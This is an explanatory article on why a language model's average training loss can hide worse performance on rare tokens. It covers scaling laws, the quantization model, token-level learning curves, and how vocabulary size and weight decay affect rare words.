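# What average training loss hides about performance on the long tail

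## Average loss and three meanings of "tail"

Given the beginning of a passage, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Developers train it by adjusting its internal numbers so that the pieces that actually came next get higher probabilities. They judge progress largely by the average loss, which measures how badly the model predicts, on average, across a very large body of text. It is easy to compute and falls smoothly as models grow, so developers use it to compare designs and plan training runs. But text has a long tail. A small number of words, topics and ways of writing make up most of it, and an enormous number of others appear rarely. The average loss can improve while performance on some of the rare ones gets worse.

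### From single tokens to one number

A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts text into tokens before the model processes it. A token is a word or part of a word, typically about four bytes long (one English letter takes up one byte). The cross-entropy loss on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The loss is 0 for a token with probability 1, 0.69 for one with probability 1/2, and 6.9 for one with probability 1/1000. These figures use natural logarithms, so their unit is the nat. Logarithms to base 2 give bits, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

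*MiLe Loss* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses the sentence "I like playing basketball" as an example. In the example, a model gives "basketball" a probability of 0.18, because "football", "golf" and other words would also fit. The other probabilities below are illustrative.

| Token | Probability, given the tokens before it | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| like | 0.03 | 3.51 |
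| playing | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| basketball | 0.18 | 1.71 |
| . | 0.30 | 1.20 |

The losses on the five tokens add up to 11.72 nats, for an average loss of 2.34. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss, so it carries the same information. Here it is about 10.4, which means the model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely tokens each time.

Bits per byte divides the same total by the text's length in bytes. The total of 11.72 nats is 16.9 bits, and the sentence has 26 bytes, counting spaces and the full stop, so the score is 0.65 bits per byte. Researchers use this measure because different tokenizers split the same text into different numbers of tokens, which distorts any average per token. The distortion can be worst for rare text. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) describes a model trained on one language and tested on another with a different script. The tokenizer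 breaks the unfamiliar script into many tiny tokens, which spreads the total loss over more tokens and makes the perplexity misleadingly low for a language the model does not know.

Bits per byte fixes much of this, but not all. In *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) point out that it equals tokens per byte times bits per token, and that the tokenizer affects both. They scored untrained models that gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability. A neutral measure would have given all these models the same score. On English web text, however, the score was lowest for a vocabulary of around 24,000 tokens, and two published tokenizers with 200,000 tokens each differed by 0.88 bits per byte. Comparisons between models that share a tokenizer avoid the problem.

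### Training loss and validation loss

Developers compute the average on the text the model learns from (training loss) and on text they hold back (validation loss). The two can differ because a model can memorise its training data. But in most large training runs, the model goes through its data about once. Each batch is then new to the model when developers record its loss, so the training loss already measures performance on new text. *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?* (2026) contrasts this with image classifiers that go over a small dataset many times. On two standard image datasets, the training method that ended with the highest training loss had the lowest test loss.

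The advantage a model gains on a batch by training on it also fades. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), the loss on a batch was lowest about 25 training steps after the model processed it, then gradually returned to the level of a model that had never trained on that batch.

Repeating training data a little barely changes the loss. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026), a small model trained for two passes over 25 billion tokens reached 1.0308 bits per byte, against 1.0296 for one pass over 50 billion fresh tokens. With 32 passes and the same total number of tokens, loss on held-out text (validation loss) was 1.4 to 3.8 times as high as with fresh data, while the larger models' training loss kept falling. In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026) used much smaller datasets of 10 to 100 million tokens and found that validation loss was lowest after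 roughly 9 to 14 passes and then rose. Training and validation loss are therefore nearly interchangeable for one or two passes, but only validation loss is reliable under heavy repetition. However, if the held-out text has the same mixture as the training data, validation loss gives a rare dialect the same tiny weight as training loss does.

### The scaling law and its floor

A scaling law is a curve that researchers fit to the losses of many training runs in order to predict larger ones. Its usual form is

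L(C) = E + k C^(−a)

where C is the amount of computation in training and E, k and a are constants that come out of the fit. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) gives the numbers from the well-known Chinchilla work of 2022: E = 1.7, k = 1070 and a = 0.154, with C in arithmetic operations. Under these constants, raising C from 10^24 to 10^25 lowers the predicted loss from about 1.92 to 1.85. A tenfold increase in computation therefore buys roughly 0.06 nats, which is worth remembering when judging whether a change in average loss is large.

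*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) identifies the floor, E, with the loss of the best possible predictor. Even that predictor would have some loss, because the next word after "I like playing" could be "basketball" or "golf". The part above the floor, L − E, is the reducible loss, which shrinks by about 30 percent with each tenfold increase in computation under the Chinchilla constants.

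In practice nobody measures the floor, E, directly, and Zhao (2026) warns in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a wrong estimate of it distorts the estimate of the exponent. The floor also depends on the training data and the test text. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) defines a separate E for each combination of the two, as the lowest loss that a model trained on that data could reach on that text. A rare subject may therefore stay at a high loss because the training data contains too little about it, even where the text itself is quite predictable. A smooth average curve also doesn't imply that each token improves smoothly, since single tokens can make most of their progress in a short stretch of training.

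### The average as a weighted sum

Divide the tokens into groups that do not overlap, for instance by subject, dialect or how common each word is. Write w_g for the share of all tokens that fall in group g, and L_g for the average loss within the group. Then

L = Σ w_g L_g

and, if the shares stay the same, any change in the average is the sum of the groups' changes multiplied by their shares. The formula is only arithmetic, but most of the difficulty with rare inputs follows from it.

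Suppose that a group with 0.1 percent of the tokens gets worse by 2.0 nats while everything else improves by 0.01. The change in the average is

0.001 × 2.0 − 0.999 × 0.01 = 0.002 − 0.00999 ≈ −0.008

The average improves by about 0.008 nats, even though the model's typical probability for the right token in the small group has fallen by a factor of e², or about 7.4. The group's loss could rise by almost 10 nats, reducing that probability by a factor of more than 20,000, before the average stopped improving.

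The small group's decline adds 0.002 nats to the average loss. According to the Chinchilla curve, about 6 percent more computation would cancel that increase at 10^24 operations. Someone who looked only at the average could not tell a model with this damage from an undamaged one trained with slightly less computation.

Choosing the groups takes judgement. Broad groups can hide failures inside them, and very small groups give noisy estimates. Zhao discusses this trade-off for training methods that minimise the loss of the worst group so that a large or easy group cannot hide a small failure. A group that nobody thought to define gets no separate score.

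### Rare, hard and harmful

The "long tail" of a language model can refer to three different things. The frequency tail is whatever is rare in the data, such as unusual words, obscure facts, and dialects with few written sources. The loss tail consists of the tokens the model predicts worst, whether common or rare. The failure tail consists of bad outputs that the model produces very rarely.

Rarer tokens are harder to predict on average. Su and colleagues ran a LLaMA model with 6.7 billion parameters (its adjustable internal numbers) on a large mixed collection of English text. They divided the tokens into three groups by frequency: the most common, covering 80 percent of the text, the next 15 percent and the rarest 5 percent. Perplexity was about 4 for the common group, 14 for the middle group and 16 for the rare group. If we multiply the corresponding losses by those shares of the text,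 common tokens account for about 69 percent of the total loss and rare ones for only about 8 percent. The average therefore mostly measures how hard common tokens are to predict, even though they are easier on average.

A rare word can also be very easy to predict. "Ouagadougou" hardly ever appears in English, but little else could follow "the capital of Burkina Faso is", and once the first few letters appear, the rest is almost certain. Context makes words more predictable throughout language, and *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (2025) notes that the uncertainty about a token given everything before it can be several bits lower than word frequencies alone would suggest.

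Common words can be hard to predict. In the basketball sentence, "like" has the highest loss of any token, even though it is one of the most frequent words in English, because so many verbs can follow "I". Further training would not remove this loss, since it is part of the loss floor. A good part of the loss tail is probably like this, and a poor score there doesn't necessarily mean the model lacks knowledge.

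Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Byte Language Models*, measured how unevenly difficulty is spread over text. For Llama-3.1-8B, 27 percent of bytes had a loss below 0.1 bits and only 1.2 percent had a loss above 4 bits. The size of the loss tail depends partly on where the tokenizer splits the text. A model they trained to predict one byte at a time had 57 percent of bytes below 0.1 bits and 7.4 percent above 4 bits, with the high losses concentrated near the boundaries of word-like chunks. When they averaged these losses over the spans of ordinary tokens, the distribution closely matched that of a token-based model.

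The failure tail differs in kind because it concerns text that the model writes. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) lists misinformation and help with cyberattacks among the documented risks of language models. A bad output can follow a common request. Suppose that many parents ask a chatbot how much of a medicine to give a child. The right answer is 5 ml, but once in 100,000 times the model writes 50 instead. Neither the question nor the token "50" is rare. With a million such questions, about ten parents would get a dangerous answer.

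This would barely change the validation loss. The validation text contains the correct dose, and moving a probability of 0.00001 from the correct token to the wrong one raises the loss on that token by only about 0.00001 nats. If the error were a hundred times more frequent, the loss on that token would rise by only about 0.001 nats, before averaging with all the other tokens in the text.

### How the mean misleads in opposite directions

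Because average loss is a weighted sum, performance on a rare group can collapse without showing in the mean. For the same reason, a few tokens can have too much influence on the mean. Loss cannot go below zero, so the loss on a token the model already predicts well can barely fall further. But loss has no upper limit, and a token to which the model assigned a probability of one in a million has a loss of nearly 14 nats.

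*When Mean CE Fails* (Guo, Dennis and colleagues, 2026) reports token losses for a small model trained on simple children's stories. The mean loss was 1.44 nats, but half of all tokens had a loss below 0.61, and 5 percent had a loss above 5.57. The hardest 5 percent of tokens therefore contribute at least 0.28 nats to the mean, nearly a fifth of it. The easier half, with ten times as many tokens, contributes at most 0.30.

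With a distribution like this, the mean loss can rise even when the model has improved on almost every token. If loss rises by 4 nats on 1 percent of tokens and falls by 0.02 nats on the other 99 percent, the average rises by about 0.02 nats. Whether this is a problem depends on what the 1 percent contains. It might be misprints and random strings, or the names and numbers that a reader most needs to be right.

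Guo and colleagues recommend reporting the median and other percentiles alongside the mean, which would expose this second pattern. The group with 0.1 percent of the tokens would still need a separate score, because a median is even less sensitive than a mean to the loss on so few tokens.

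## How a smooth average forms from tokens learned one at a time

A model's average loss could fall smoothly because the model improves slightly on every token throughout training, or because it learns an enormous number of separate things, each fairly suddenly, with the common ones first and the rare ones last. In the second case, the model learns mostly rare things late in training, and a tiny change in the average can reflect a lot of learning. Several theories of scaling laws describe the second case, and in 2026 researchers tested it on individual tokens in large training runs.

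### From rare patterns to a power law

In *Learning Curve Theory* (2021), Hutter analysed a lookup table, which is about the simplest learner there is. Each example has one feature, such as a word, that fully determines the right answer, and the learner answers correctly only if it has seen that feature before. After D examples, a feature with frequency p is still unseen with probability (1 − p)^D, so the expected error is the sum of p(1 − p)^D over all features. The learner has almost certainly seen any feature much more common than 1/D, so the error comes from features with a frequency of around 1/D or less.

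How fast the error falls with more training data depends on how the feature frequencies are distributed. With a fixed number of equally common features, the error falls exponentially. If frequencies shrink exponentially from each feature to the next, it falls as 1/D, where D is the amount of training data. That is much faster than the loss of real language models falls. The error follows a slow power law, like the loss of real models, when the frequencies themselves follow a power law, as word frequencies roughly do (Zipf's law).

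In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) extended this idea to neural networks. They suppose that a model learns indivisible patterns, which they call quanta. A pattern might be a fact or a skill such as continuing a numbered list. In their account, a model has either learned a pattern or it hasn't, and it learns the most frequently useful ones first.

Suppose that the k-th most common pattern is needed for a fraction

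p_k = c k^(−(1+a))

of all tokens. The number a sets how quickly patterns get rarer, and c makes the fractions add up to 1. (Neither a nor k has anything to do with the constants of the same name in the Chinchilla curve.) Suppose also that a model needs m examples of a pattern to learn it. In D training tokens, pattern k turns up about D p_k times, so the rarest pattern the model learns, number n, is the one for which D p_n = m. Solving for n gives

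n = (cD/m)^(1/(1+a))

Tokens that need a pattern beyond number n still have a higher loss than necessary. Their share of the text is the sum of p_k over all k above n, which is close to (c/a) n^(−a). If each of these tokens costs d extra nats, the reducible loss is

R = d (c/a) n^(−a)

Putting in the formula for n shows that R falls as D^(−a/(1+a)), which is a power law in the amount of data.

With a = 0.24, the number of patterns grows as D^0.806 and the reducible loss falls as D^(−0.194). With ten times the data, the model therefore learns about 6.4 times as many patterns, but its reducible loss falls by only about 36 percent. These numbers are linked because ten times the data lets the model learn patterns that are ten times rarer, and 6.4 times as many patterns at a tenth of the frequency make up 0.64 times as much text.

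The table works this out for a model that needs 100 examples of each pattern. The threshold of 100 is only an illustration.

| Training tokens | Patterns learned | Tokens that need an unlearned pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 20,000 | 8.2% |
| 1 billion | 125,000 | 5.2% |
| 10 billion | 800,000 | 3.3% |
| 100 billion | 5.1 million | 2.1% |

Between 10 and 100 billion tokens, the model learns about 4.3 million patterns, more than five times as many as it knew before, but they improve its predictions on only 1.2 percent of tokens. Halving the reducible loss at any point in training takes about 36 times as much data.

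### What each pattern is worth

The derivation uses the same d for every pattern, which assumes that learning a rare pattern reduces the loss on each token that depends on it by as many nats as learning a common one. This assumption is convenient but may well be wrong. A model that hasn't learned a pattern might predict tokens from their overall frequency, and then learning a rare pattern would reduce the loss more each time the pattern applied.

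Michaud and colleagues also worked out this alternative, in which the reducible loss falls slightly more slowly than a power law because the remaining rare patterns, once learned, reduce the loss more on each token where they apply. In the table's example, going from 1 to 10 billion tokens would cut the reducible loss by about 29 percent instead of 36. If learning a pattern always multiplies the right token's probability by the same factor, the loss follows the original power law. The general shape of the curve therefore doesn't depend much on the assumption.

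None of these versions weights a pattern by how much it matters to anyone. A dangerous drug interaction and the score of an old football match count equally if they come up equally often and learning them lowers the loss by the same number of nats.

### Tests on puzzles and real models

Michaud and colleagues first built a dataset in which their assumptions hold by design. It contains 500 kinds of puzzle, whose frequencies follow a power law with a = 0.4. Each input consists of a label for one puzzle and 100 random bits, and the network must decide whether the number of ones at three particular positions is odd or even. The positions differ between puzzles, so the network has to learn each one separately.

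The loss on each puzzle stayed flat for a while and then dropped, at a different time for each puzzle, while the average loss over all the puzzles fell smoothly. The number of puzzles learned grew roughly as the formula for n predicts. But a puzzle ten times rarer took only about 6.5 times as long to learn, not ten times as the theory predicts, so the loss fell faster over training than expected. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model usually underestimates how fast the loss falls.

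Real language was more complicated. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on about 10 million tokens for seven Pythia models, which are openly available and differ in size. On some tokens, the loss dropped at one model size, but on most it improved at several. They call the first kind of token monogenic and the second polygenic, by analogy with traits that depend on one gene or many. "Ouagadougou" after "the capital of Burkina Faso is" could be polygenic, because a model might first learn that a place name comes next, then that it should be an African city, and only later which one.

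The researchers had only one training run per model size, so some of the sudden drops in loss could be noise. They also think their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns comes in discrete pieces. Gradual improvement is typical of language models, and a theory without discrete pieces might explain it more simply.

The value a = 0.24 comes from an attempt to find the patterns directly. Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and computed the gradient for each, the direction in which training on that token would change the model's parameters. They grouped tokens with similar gradients, assuming that the model uses the same mechanism for them. Many groups made sense, such as one for continuing a sequence of numbers. When they ranked the groups by size, the sizes fell with a slope of about −1.24, which corresponds to a =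 0.24.

That estimate is rough. The fall in Pythia's loss with model size implied a slope of −1.08, but Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty of their method at 0.2 or more. On the puzzle dataset, where the true slope was −1.4, the same method gave about −1.1. With a = 0.08, a model trained on ten times the data would learn 8.4 times as many patterns, but its reducible loss would fall by only 16 percent. These figures are uncertain, but for any small a, the number of patterns learned grows much faster than the loss falls.

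### Earlier work on single tokens

Researchers began tracking individual tokens before anyone could test the theory properly. In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) studied Meta's OPT models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. They sorted tokens by whether their perplexity was still falling, had levelled off or was rising. The tokens that levelled off early were mostly prepositions, determiners and punctuation. Tokens that levelled off in the 1.3-billion-parameter model also did so in larger models, but many that levelled off in the largest model were still improving in smaller ones.

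Loss rose on some tokens during training. On many of the tokens where the 1.3-billion-parameter model was getting worse, the larger models got worse at first and then improved. Someone who stopped training before the loss on these tokens came back down would have a model with a lower average loss but a higher loss on these tokens than it had earlier. Xia and colleagues could not find what the tokens had in common.

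They also found that models of different sizes made similar predictions once they reached the same perplexity, and concluded that models learn the same things in the same order. This is some of the best evidence that average loss is informative about a model's individual predictions. But all the models were trained on the same data, and the sorting rules covered only about 60 percent of tokens, leaving out those whose losses fluctuated most.

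According to *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size* (2024), models of all sizes learn to predict rare words later in training, and larger models end up predicting them more accurately.

### Fitting a step to every token

*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test so far. It draws on more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion tokens. It builds on two findings from 2024. Lin and colleagues found that token losses don't fall uniformly, and that some of the changes reflect learning and others are noise. Chang and colleagues found that a token's learning curve is reproducible from one training run to another.

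Wang and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve, a sigmoid, to the loss of each token in a validation set:

loss(t) ≈ final loss + drop × [1 − σ(s(t − T))], where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The amount of training so far is t. The loss starts on a high plateau, falls, and settles on a lower one. The token's learning time, T, is when half the drop has happened. The value of s sets how sudden the drop is. The researchers also allowed the curve to go up, since models sometimes forget.

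Each token lowers the average loss only around its own learning time. If all the drops have about the same size and shape, the slope of the average curve depends mainly on how many tokens are learned at each point in training. Wang and colleagues call the distribution of learning times the learning-time spectrum. To reconstruct the slope, they placed a copy of one shared drop shape at each token's learning time and added up the copies.

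They did this along three axes:

| What varied | Models | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | One model with 1.5 billion parameters | 300 billion tokens |
| Amount of data | 50 runs of a model with 290 million parameters | 1 to 35 billion tokens |
| Model size | 60 models with about 400 million to 6 billion parameters | 10 billion tokens each |

In all three cases, many tokens were learned early and progressively fewer later, roughly following a power law. The reconstructed slope closely matched the real one. The method also worked for much smaller models with other data mixtures and tokenizers, where it explained 95.5 to 98.8 percent of the variation in the slope.

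Part of this agreement was expected, because the average loss is the mean of the token losses, so curves that fit the tokens reasonably well will also average to something close to it. Replacing all the individual drops with one shared shape is more informative, because it could easily have failed, for instance if late tokens had much larger or more gradual drops than early ones.

Wang and colleagues compared seven kinds of text, from general web pages to computer code, and found a median drop between 0.79 and 0.86 for each. The kinds of text differed mainly in when the model learned them. The equal-contribution assumption therefore looks better than one might have guessed when comparing kinds of text, although medians can hide a lot of variation between tokens.

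A controlled experiment by Wang and colleagues supports the idea that the data determines the shape of the loss curve. They trained a small model on arithmetic expressions of ten different lengths, where longer expressions are harder. When all lengths were equally common, the model still learned the short ones first, but its average loss fell in a nearly straight line, with no clear power law.

### What models learn late

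In the 300-billion-token run, the model learned tokens in books, papers and general web text earliest on average. Mathematics and factual knowledge came next, followed by question answering, explicit reasoning and finally code. The model learned rare tokens later than common ones. It also learned tokens later if it needed a long stretch of preceding text to predict them well, and the delay kept growing for tokens that needed more than 256 tokens of context.

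These categories overlap, and a token learned late isn't necessarily a rare word. A closing bracket is one of the most common tokens in code, but predicting where it belongs may require a model to track something that began hundreds of tokens earlier, and such situations are rare.

Wang and colleagues then used learning times to speed up training. They used a 290-million-parameter model to estimate the learning times of a billion candidate tokens. From step 2,000, they gave more weight to text samples with many tokens that the model was due to learn between steps 2,000 and 3,800, and less weight to samples with few. Validation loss fell 11 percent faster than with the original mixture.

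The faster fall in average loss is useful, but a method that favours whatever a model can learn next could still delay learning of rarer material.

Another of their experiments shows that the average loss depends little on data the model cannot yet learn. Partway through training the arithmetic model, they replaced the correct answers with wrong ones in 5 percent of the new training data, using examples of a kind the model had not learned by the end of an earlier full run. Over the next 10,000 steps, the validation loss was almost the same as with correct answers. When they instead corrupted examples of a kind the model had learned early, the loss jumped because the model forgot some of what it had learned. If language models behave similarly, errors in the hardest or rarest part of a dataset could go unnoticed until a model is good enough to learn from that part.

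### Sudden steps or gradual improvement?

*Understanding Scaling Laws With Token-Level Analysis*, a 2026 ICLR paper, tracked the validation losses of individual tokens while training OLMo-2, an open language model, on several different amounts of data. The losses were noisy and varied greatly between tokens, with no obvious shared form, though power laws fit a substantial fraction of them well. The average loss followed a clean power law only when it was taken over enough tokens.

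In both studies, the average curve is much more regular than the curves of single tokens. For the typical token, Wang and colleagues see a step and argue that individual tokens don't follow power laws, whereas in the OLMo-2 study many tokens' curves are close to a power law.

Part of the disagreement may come from tokens that depend on several patterns. Suppose a token depends on three, which the model learns after 1, 10 and 100 billion training tokens, and each lowers the loss by 0.8 nats. With noisy measurements at a limited number of checkpoints, these three drops would be hard to tell from a gradual decline, and a power law might fit them well. A sigmoid would fit the largest drop and leave the others as noise. Michaud and colleagues' finding that most tokens improve at several model sizes makes this explanation quite plausible.

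Loss can fall in steps on single tokens and still fall smoothly on whole text samples, because each sample averages over many tokens. In a second version of their reweighting method, Wang and colleagues fitted power laws to the losses of whole samples and used them to predict which samples the model would benefit from most. This gave a speed-up of about 12 percent.

To settle the question, researchers could fit both kinds of curve to the same tokens and compare how well each predicts checkpoints left out of the fit. They would need to allow for the sigmoid's extra flexibility, since it has four adjustable numbers and a power law with a floor has three. They could also train the same model many times from different random starting points and average each token's loss over the runs. If the drop spreads out into a slope instead of staying sharp, its timing was largely chance and not a real step.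 Wang and colleagues show examples of tokens whose drops come at similar times in three runs, which favours real steps, but a few chosen examples can't establish how common such tokens are.

A model could learn rare patterns later than common ones whether it learns each pattern suddenly or gradually.

### Other explanations of the curve

A smooth power law in the average doesn't prove that the quantization model is right, because other mechanisms produce one too. Barkeshli and colleagues (2026) obtained power laws from artificial data, such as random walks on graphs, that contained no obvious power law.

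Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, start from context length. Earlier tokens help predict the next one, but the statistical link between two tokens weakens with distance. In a small dataset, chance fluctuations hide the weak links. These fluctuations shrink as 1/√D, where D is the size of the dataset, so more data lets a model use tokens further back.

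Two exponents measured from a text then determine how fast the loss falls. The correlation between tokens n places apart falls as n^(−β), and the uncertainty about the next token, given the previous n, approaches its floor as n^(−γ). The usable context grows as D^(1/(2β)), and the reducible loss falls as D^(−γ/(2β)). For TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88, which gives a predicted loss exponent of 0.185. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent was 0.141. Both predictions agreed well with models the team trained, without being fitted to the loss curves.

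With the TinyStories numbers, ten times the data makes the usable context 3.7 times as long and cuts the reducible loss by 35 percent. The quantization model with a = 0.24 gives 36 percent, so we can't determine which explanation is right from the size of the exponent alone. The explanations may also partly overlap, because Wang and colleagues found that tokens which need long contexts are learned late, and any specific long context is rare. But Cagnetta and colleagues tested their theory only up to contexts of a few tens of tokens, and leave open whether it holds for today's models, which train on trillions of tokens.

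A third explanation concerns model size and is harder to reconcile with learning one pattern at a time. Models represent features, such as words and concepts, as directions in a space with as many dimensions as the model's width. There are far more features than dimensions, so the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), Liu, Liu and Gore studied this with a small artificial model. When they discouraged overlap, the model represented only the most frequent features, as in the quantization model. When they encouraged it, the model represented every feature, and the loss came from interference between them. That interference shrinks in proportion to 1/width, largely regardless of how common the features are.

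Real models appear to be in the second situation. Across four model families with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, Liu and colleagues found that the part of the loss related to model size fell as width to the power −0.91, close to the predicted −1. If this is the main reason bigger models do better, widening a model should sharpen many common and rare features at once. But Wang and colleagues found tokens with distinct drops at particular model sizes, which looks more like learning one pattern at a time. Liu and colleagues did not study the effect of more data, so their explanation could hold for model size while something like the quantization model holds for data.

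### What small late gains consist of

On balance, the evidence suggests that when a model's average loss falls slowly late in training, most of the improvement comes from rare patterns. In the worked example, suppose each pattern saves 0.8 nats whenever it applies, close to the median drop that Wang and colleagues measured. Going from 10 billion to 100 billion training tokens would then lower the average loss by only about 0.01 nats. That drop would come from 4.3 million new patterns, each applying to about one token in 360 million on average.

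A difference of 0.01 nats in loss between two models is probably negligible for common text, but it could also mean that one model has learned millions of facts, idioms and programming conventions that the other hasn't. How well models recall rare facts, though, depends on their size as well as on how often those facts appear in the training data.

Tokens are not always learned one at a time. Developers usually make the training updates smaller towards the end of a run, which often makes loss fall quickly across many kinds of token. Wang and colleagues did not do this in their 300-billion-token run, so it did not cause that run's late gains. Liu and colleagues' work suggests that widening a model may also help common and rare features together.

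Rare patterns can involve common tokens. Since common tokens make up most of the total loss, much of the improvement late in training may occur on common tokens, such as closing brackets, in unusual contexts. A test limited to rare words would miss this improvement.

Average loss also reveals little about which rare patterns a model has learned. Two models trained on different data can reach the same average loss and learn much the same common patterns, yet differ considerably in the rare ones. Wang and colleagues trained their arithmetic model on two mixtures of easy and hard expressions and compared the order in which it learned the same test examples. The two orders were similar overall, with a correlation of 0.87, but they agreed less and less for examples learned later. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) argues that averaging token losses discards information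 that would help predict performance on specific tasks.

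## Training choices that move common and rare tokens in opposite directions

Two models trained on the same text can still differ in how well they predict rare tokens. Before a large training run, developers choose a tokenizer, an optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into changes to the model's parameters) and many other settings, largely by comparing average losses in smaller runs. Some of these choices improve predictions of common tokens but worsen those of rare ones. Others raise the average loss even though they improve predictions of most tokens.

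### Larger vocabularies

A tokenizer's vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can use. In *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training*, Chung and Kim trained otherwise identical models with vocabularies of 24,000 to 196,000 tokens. To compare the models fairly, they measured the loss on whole words, summing the losses on a word's pieces when a tokenizer split it.

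They looked separately at the 2,500 most common words, which make up about three quarters of the text, and at the 20,000 rarest. The table shows the changes from the smallest vocabulary to the largest, with losses in nats.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Average loss | Change on common words | Loss on rarest words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 million | 10 billion | 3.18 → 3.14 | −0.10 | 11.18 → 13.40 |
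| 85 million | 30 billion | 2.99 → 2.94 | −0.10 | 10.20 → 11.79 |
| 450 million | 10 billion | 2.99 → 2.89 | −0.10 | 9.69 → 12.76 |

In the first row, the probability that the model typically assigned to the correct rare word fell from about 1 in 72,000 to 1 in 660,000, while the average loss improved.

Nearly all the common words already had their own token in the 24,000-token vocabulary, so the larger vocabularies added almost no new tokens for them. Chung and Kim argue that these words still benefited because the tokenized text as a whole became about 5 percent more compressible, which made its regularities easier to learn.

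A large vocabulary probably harms rare words because the model sees too few examples of their tokens. With a small vocabulary, the tokenizer splits a rare word into pieces that also occur in other words, so the model sees each piece often. With a large vocabulary, the word may have its own token, which the model has to learn from the word's few appearances. Consistent with this, tripling the training data shrank the increase in rare-word loss from 2.2 to 1.6 nats. A model trained on trillions of tokens would see the same words far more often, and the harm might shift to even rarer ones.

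The average hides how much of the improvement on common words was offset by higher loss on everything else. In the run with 30 billion tokens, the common words' share of the total loss fell from 77.6 to 74.2 percent. Multiplying these shares by the average losses implies that common words lowered the average by about 0.14 nats and everything else raised it by about 0.09, for a net reduction of 0.05.

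Benchmark scores also rose. The same 2,500 words make up 72 to 78 percent of the text in the benchmarks that Chung and Kim examined, which cover school science and everyday reasoning. These tests give rare words about as little weight as the average loss does, so a better score is no evidence that the model still handles rare words well. In machine translation, however, earlier research found that a more uneven token distribution makes results worse. Chung and Kim suggest that this is because the usual scoring method penalises every missing word, including rare ones.

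Increasing the size of Pythia models brought similar gains on the common words without raising loss on rare words. Loss on the common words fell from 4.48 nats at 160 million parameters to 3.76 at 1 billion and 3.38 at 6.9 billion.

### Weight decay

Weight decay shrinks every parameter by a tiny fraction at each training step, so a parameter stays large only if gradient updates keep offsetting the shrinkage. Developers use it to stabilise training, and it often lowers the final loss. The coefficient λ sets its strength, and a common default is 0.1.

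In *The Fair Language Model Paradox*, Pinto, Galanti and Balestriero (2024) trained models with 270 million to 3 billion parameters on film reviews, using different values of λ. They calculated both the ordinary average loss and a token-balanced loss, which averages the loss for each token in the vocabulary separately and then takes the mean of those averages, so that a token with three occurrences counts as much as "the".

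| λ | Average training loss | Token-balanced training loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.051 | 0.066 |
| 0.1 | 0.052 | 0.070 |
| 0.3 | 0.054 | 0.078 |
| 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.090 |
| 1.0 | 0.068 | 0.163 |

At the common setting of λ = 0.1, neither the average loss nor the balanced loss had changed much from its value at λ = 0. At λ = 0.5, the average loss had risen by only 0.005 nats and the balanced loss by 0.024. At λ = 1, the balanced loss was about two and a half times its original value.

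Pinto and colleagues explain the pattern with a simplified model, in which the network can choose its internal representation of each text freely but pays a penalty for large numbers. Learning a token reduces the loss in proportion to how often the token occurs. If it occurs too seldom, the reduction isn't worth the penalty, and the best solution ignores the token altogether. This happens to every token with

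n ≤ λ_W λ_H N² (V − 1)/V

where n is the number of times the token occurs, N is the total number of tokens to predict, V is the size of the vocabulary, and λ_W and λ_H are the penalties on the output weights and the internal representations. Doubling both penalties makes the cutoff four times as high. The formula gives a plausible reason for the effect, but it doesn't quite describe the experiments, in which the optimiser shrank the parameters directly and did not add a penalty to the loss.

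The bigger problem is that these are training losses on a small dataset. The smaller models went through the 25,000 reviews about 26 times, and a loss of 0.05 nats means they had largely memorised the reviews. Weight decay made it harder to memorise rare tokens. We can't tell from training losses whether it also made the models worse at predicting rare tokens in new text, and less memorisation might even have helped.

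*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that values of λ below 0.1 have little effect on pretraining loss, but that the value with the lowest validation loss is above 0.1 for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter. Developers who tune λ for average loss could therefore choose a value in the range where Pinto and colleagues saw harm.

*Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining* (2026) reports more reassuring results. Using a weight decay of λ = 0.3 for the first tenth of training, instead of a constant 0.01, lowered the final validation loss on web text, mathematics, code and multilingual text. The ranking of the four by improvement changed considerably between the end of the strong decay and the end of training, so an early check would have been misleading about which subjects gained most. However, each of these four losses is itself an average,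 so it is a poor guide to performance on the rare tokens within a subject.

The damage is clearest for tokens that never occur in training. A model represents each token it reads by a list of numbers called an embedding. If a token never appears, no gradient reaches its input embedding, and weight decay keeps shrinking it. *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* (2026) reports 251 input embeddings that had shrunk almost to zero in OLMoE, an open model trained on about 5 trillion tokens. None of those 251 tokens occurred in a sample of 364 million training tokens, and every token that did occur had an embedding of ordinary size.

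Weight decay can evidently erase unused tokens. The evidence that ordinary values harm rare tokens in large-scale pretraining is still thin.

### Why gradient descent is slow on rare tokens

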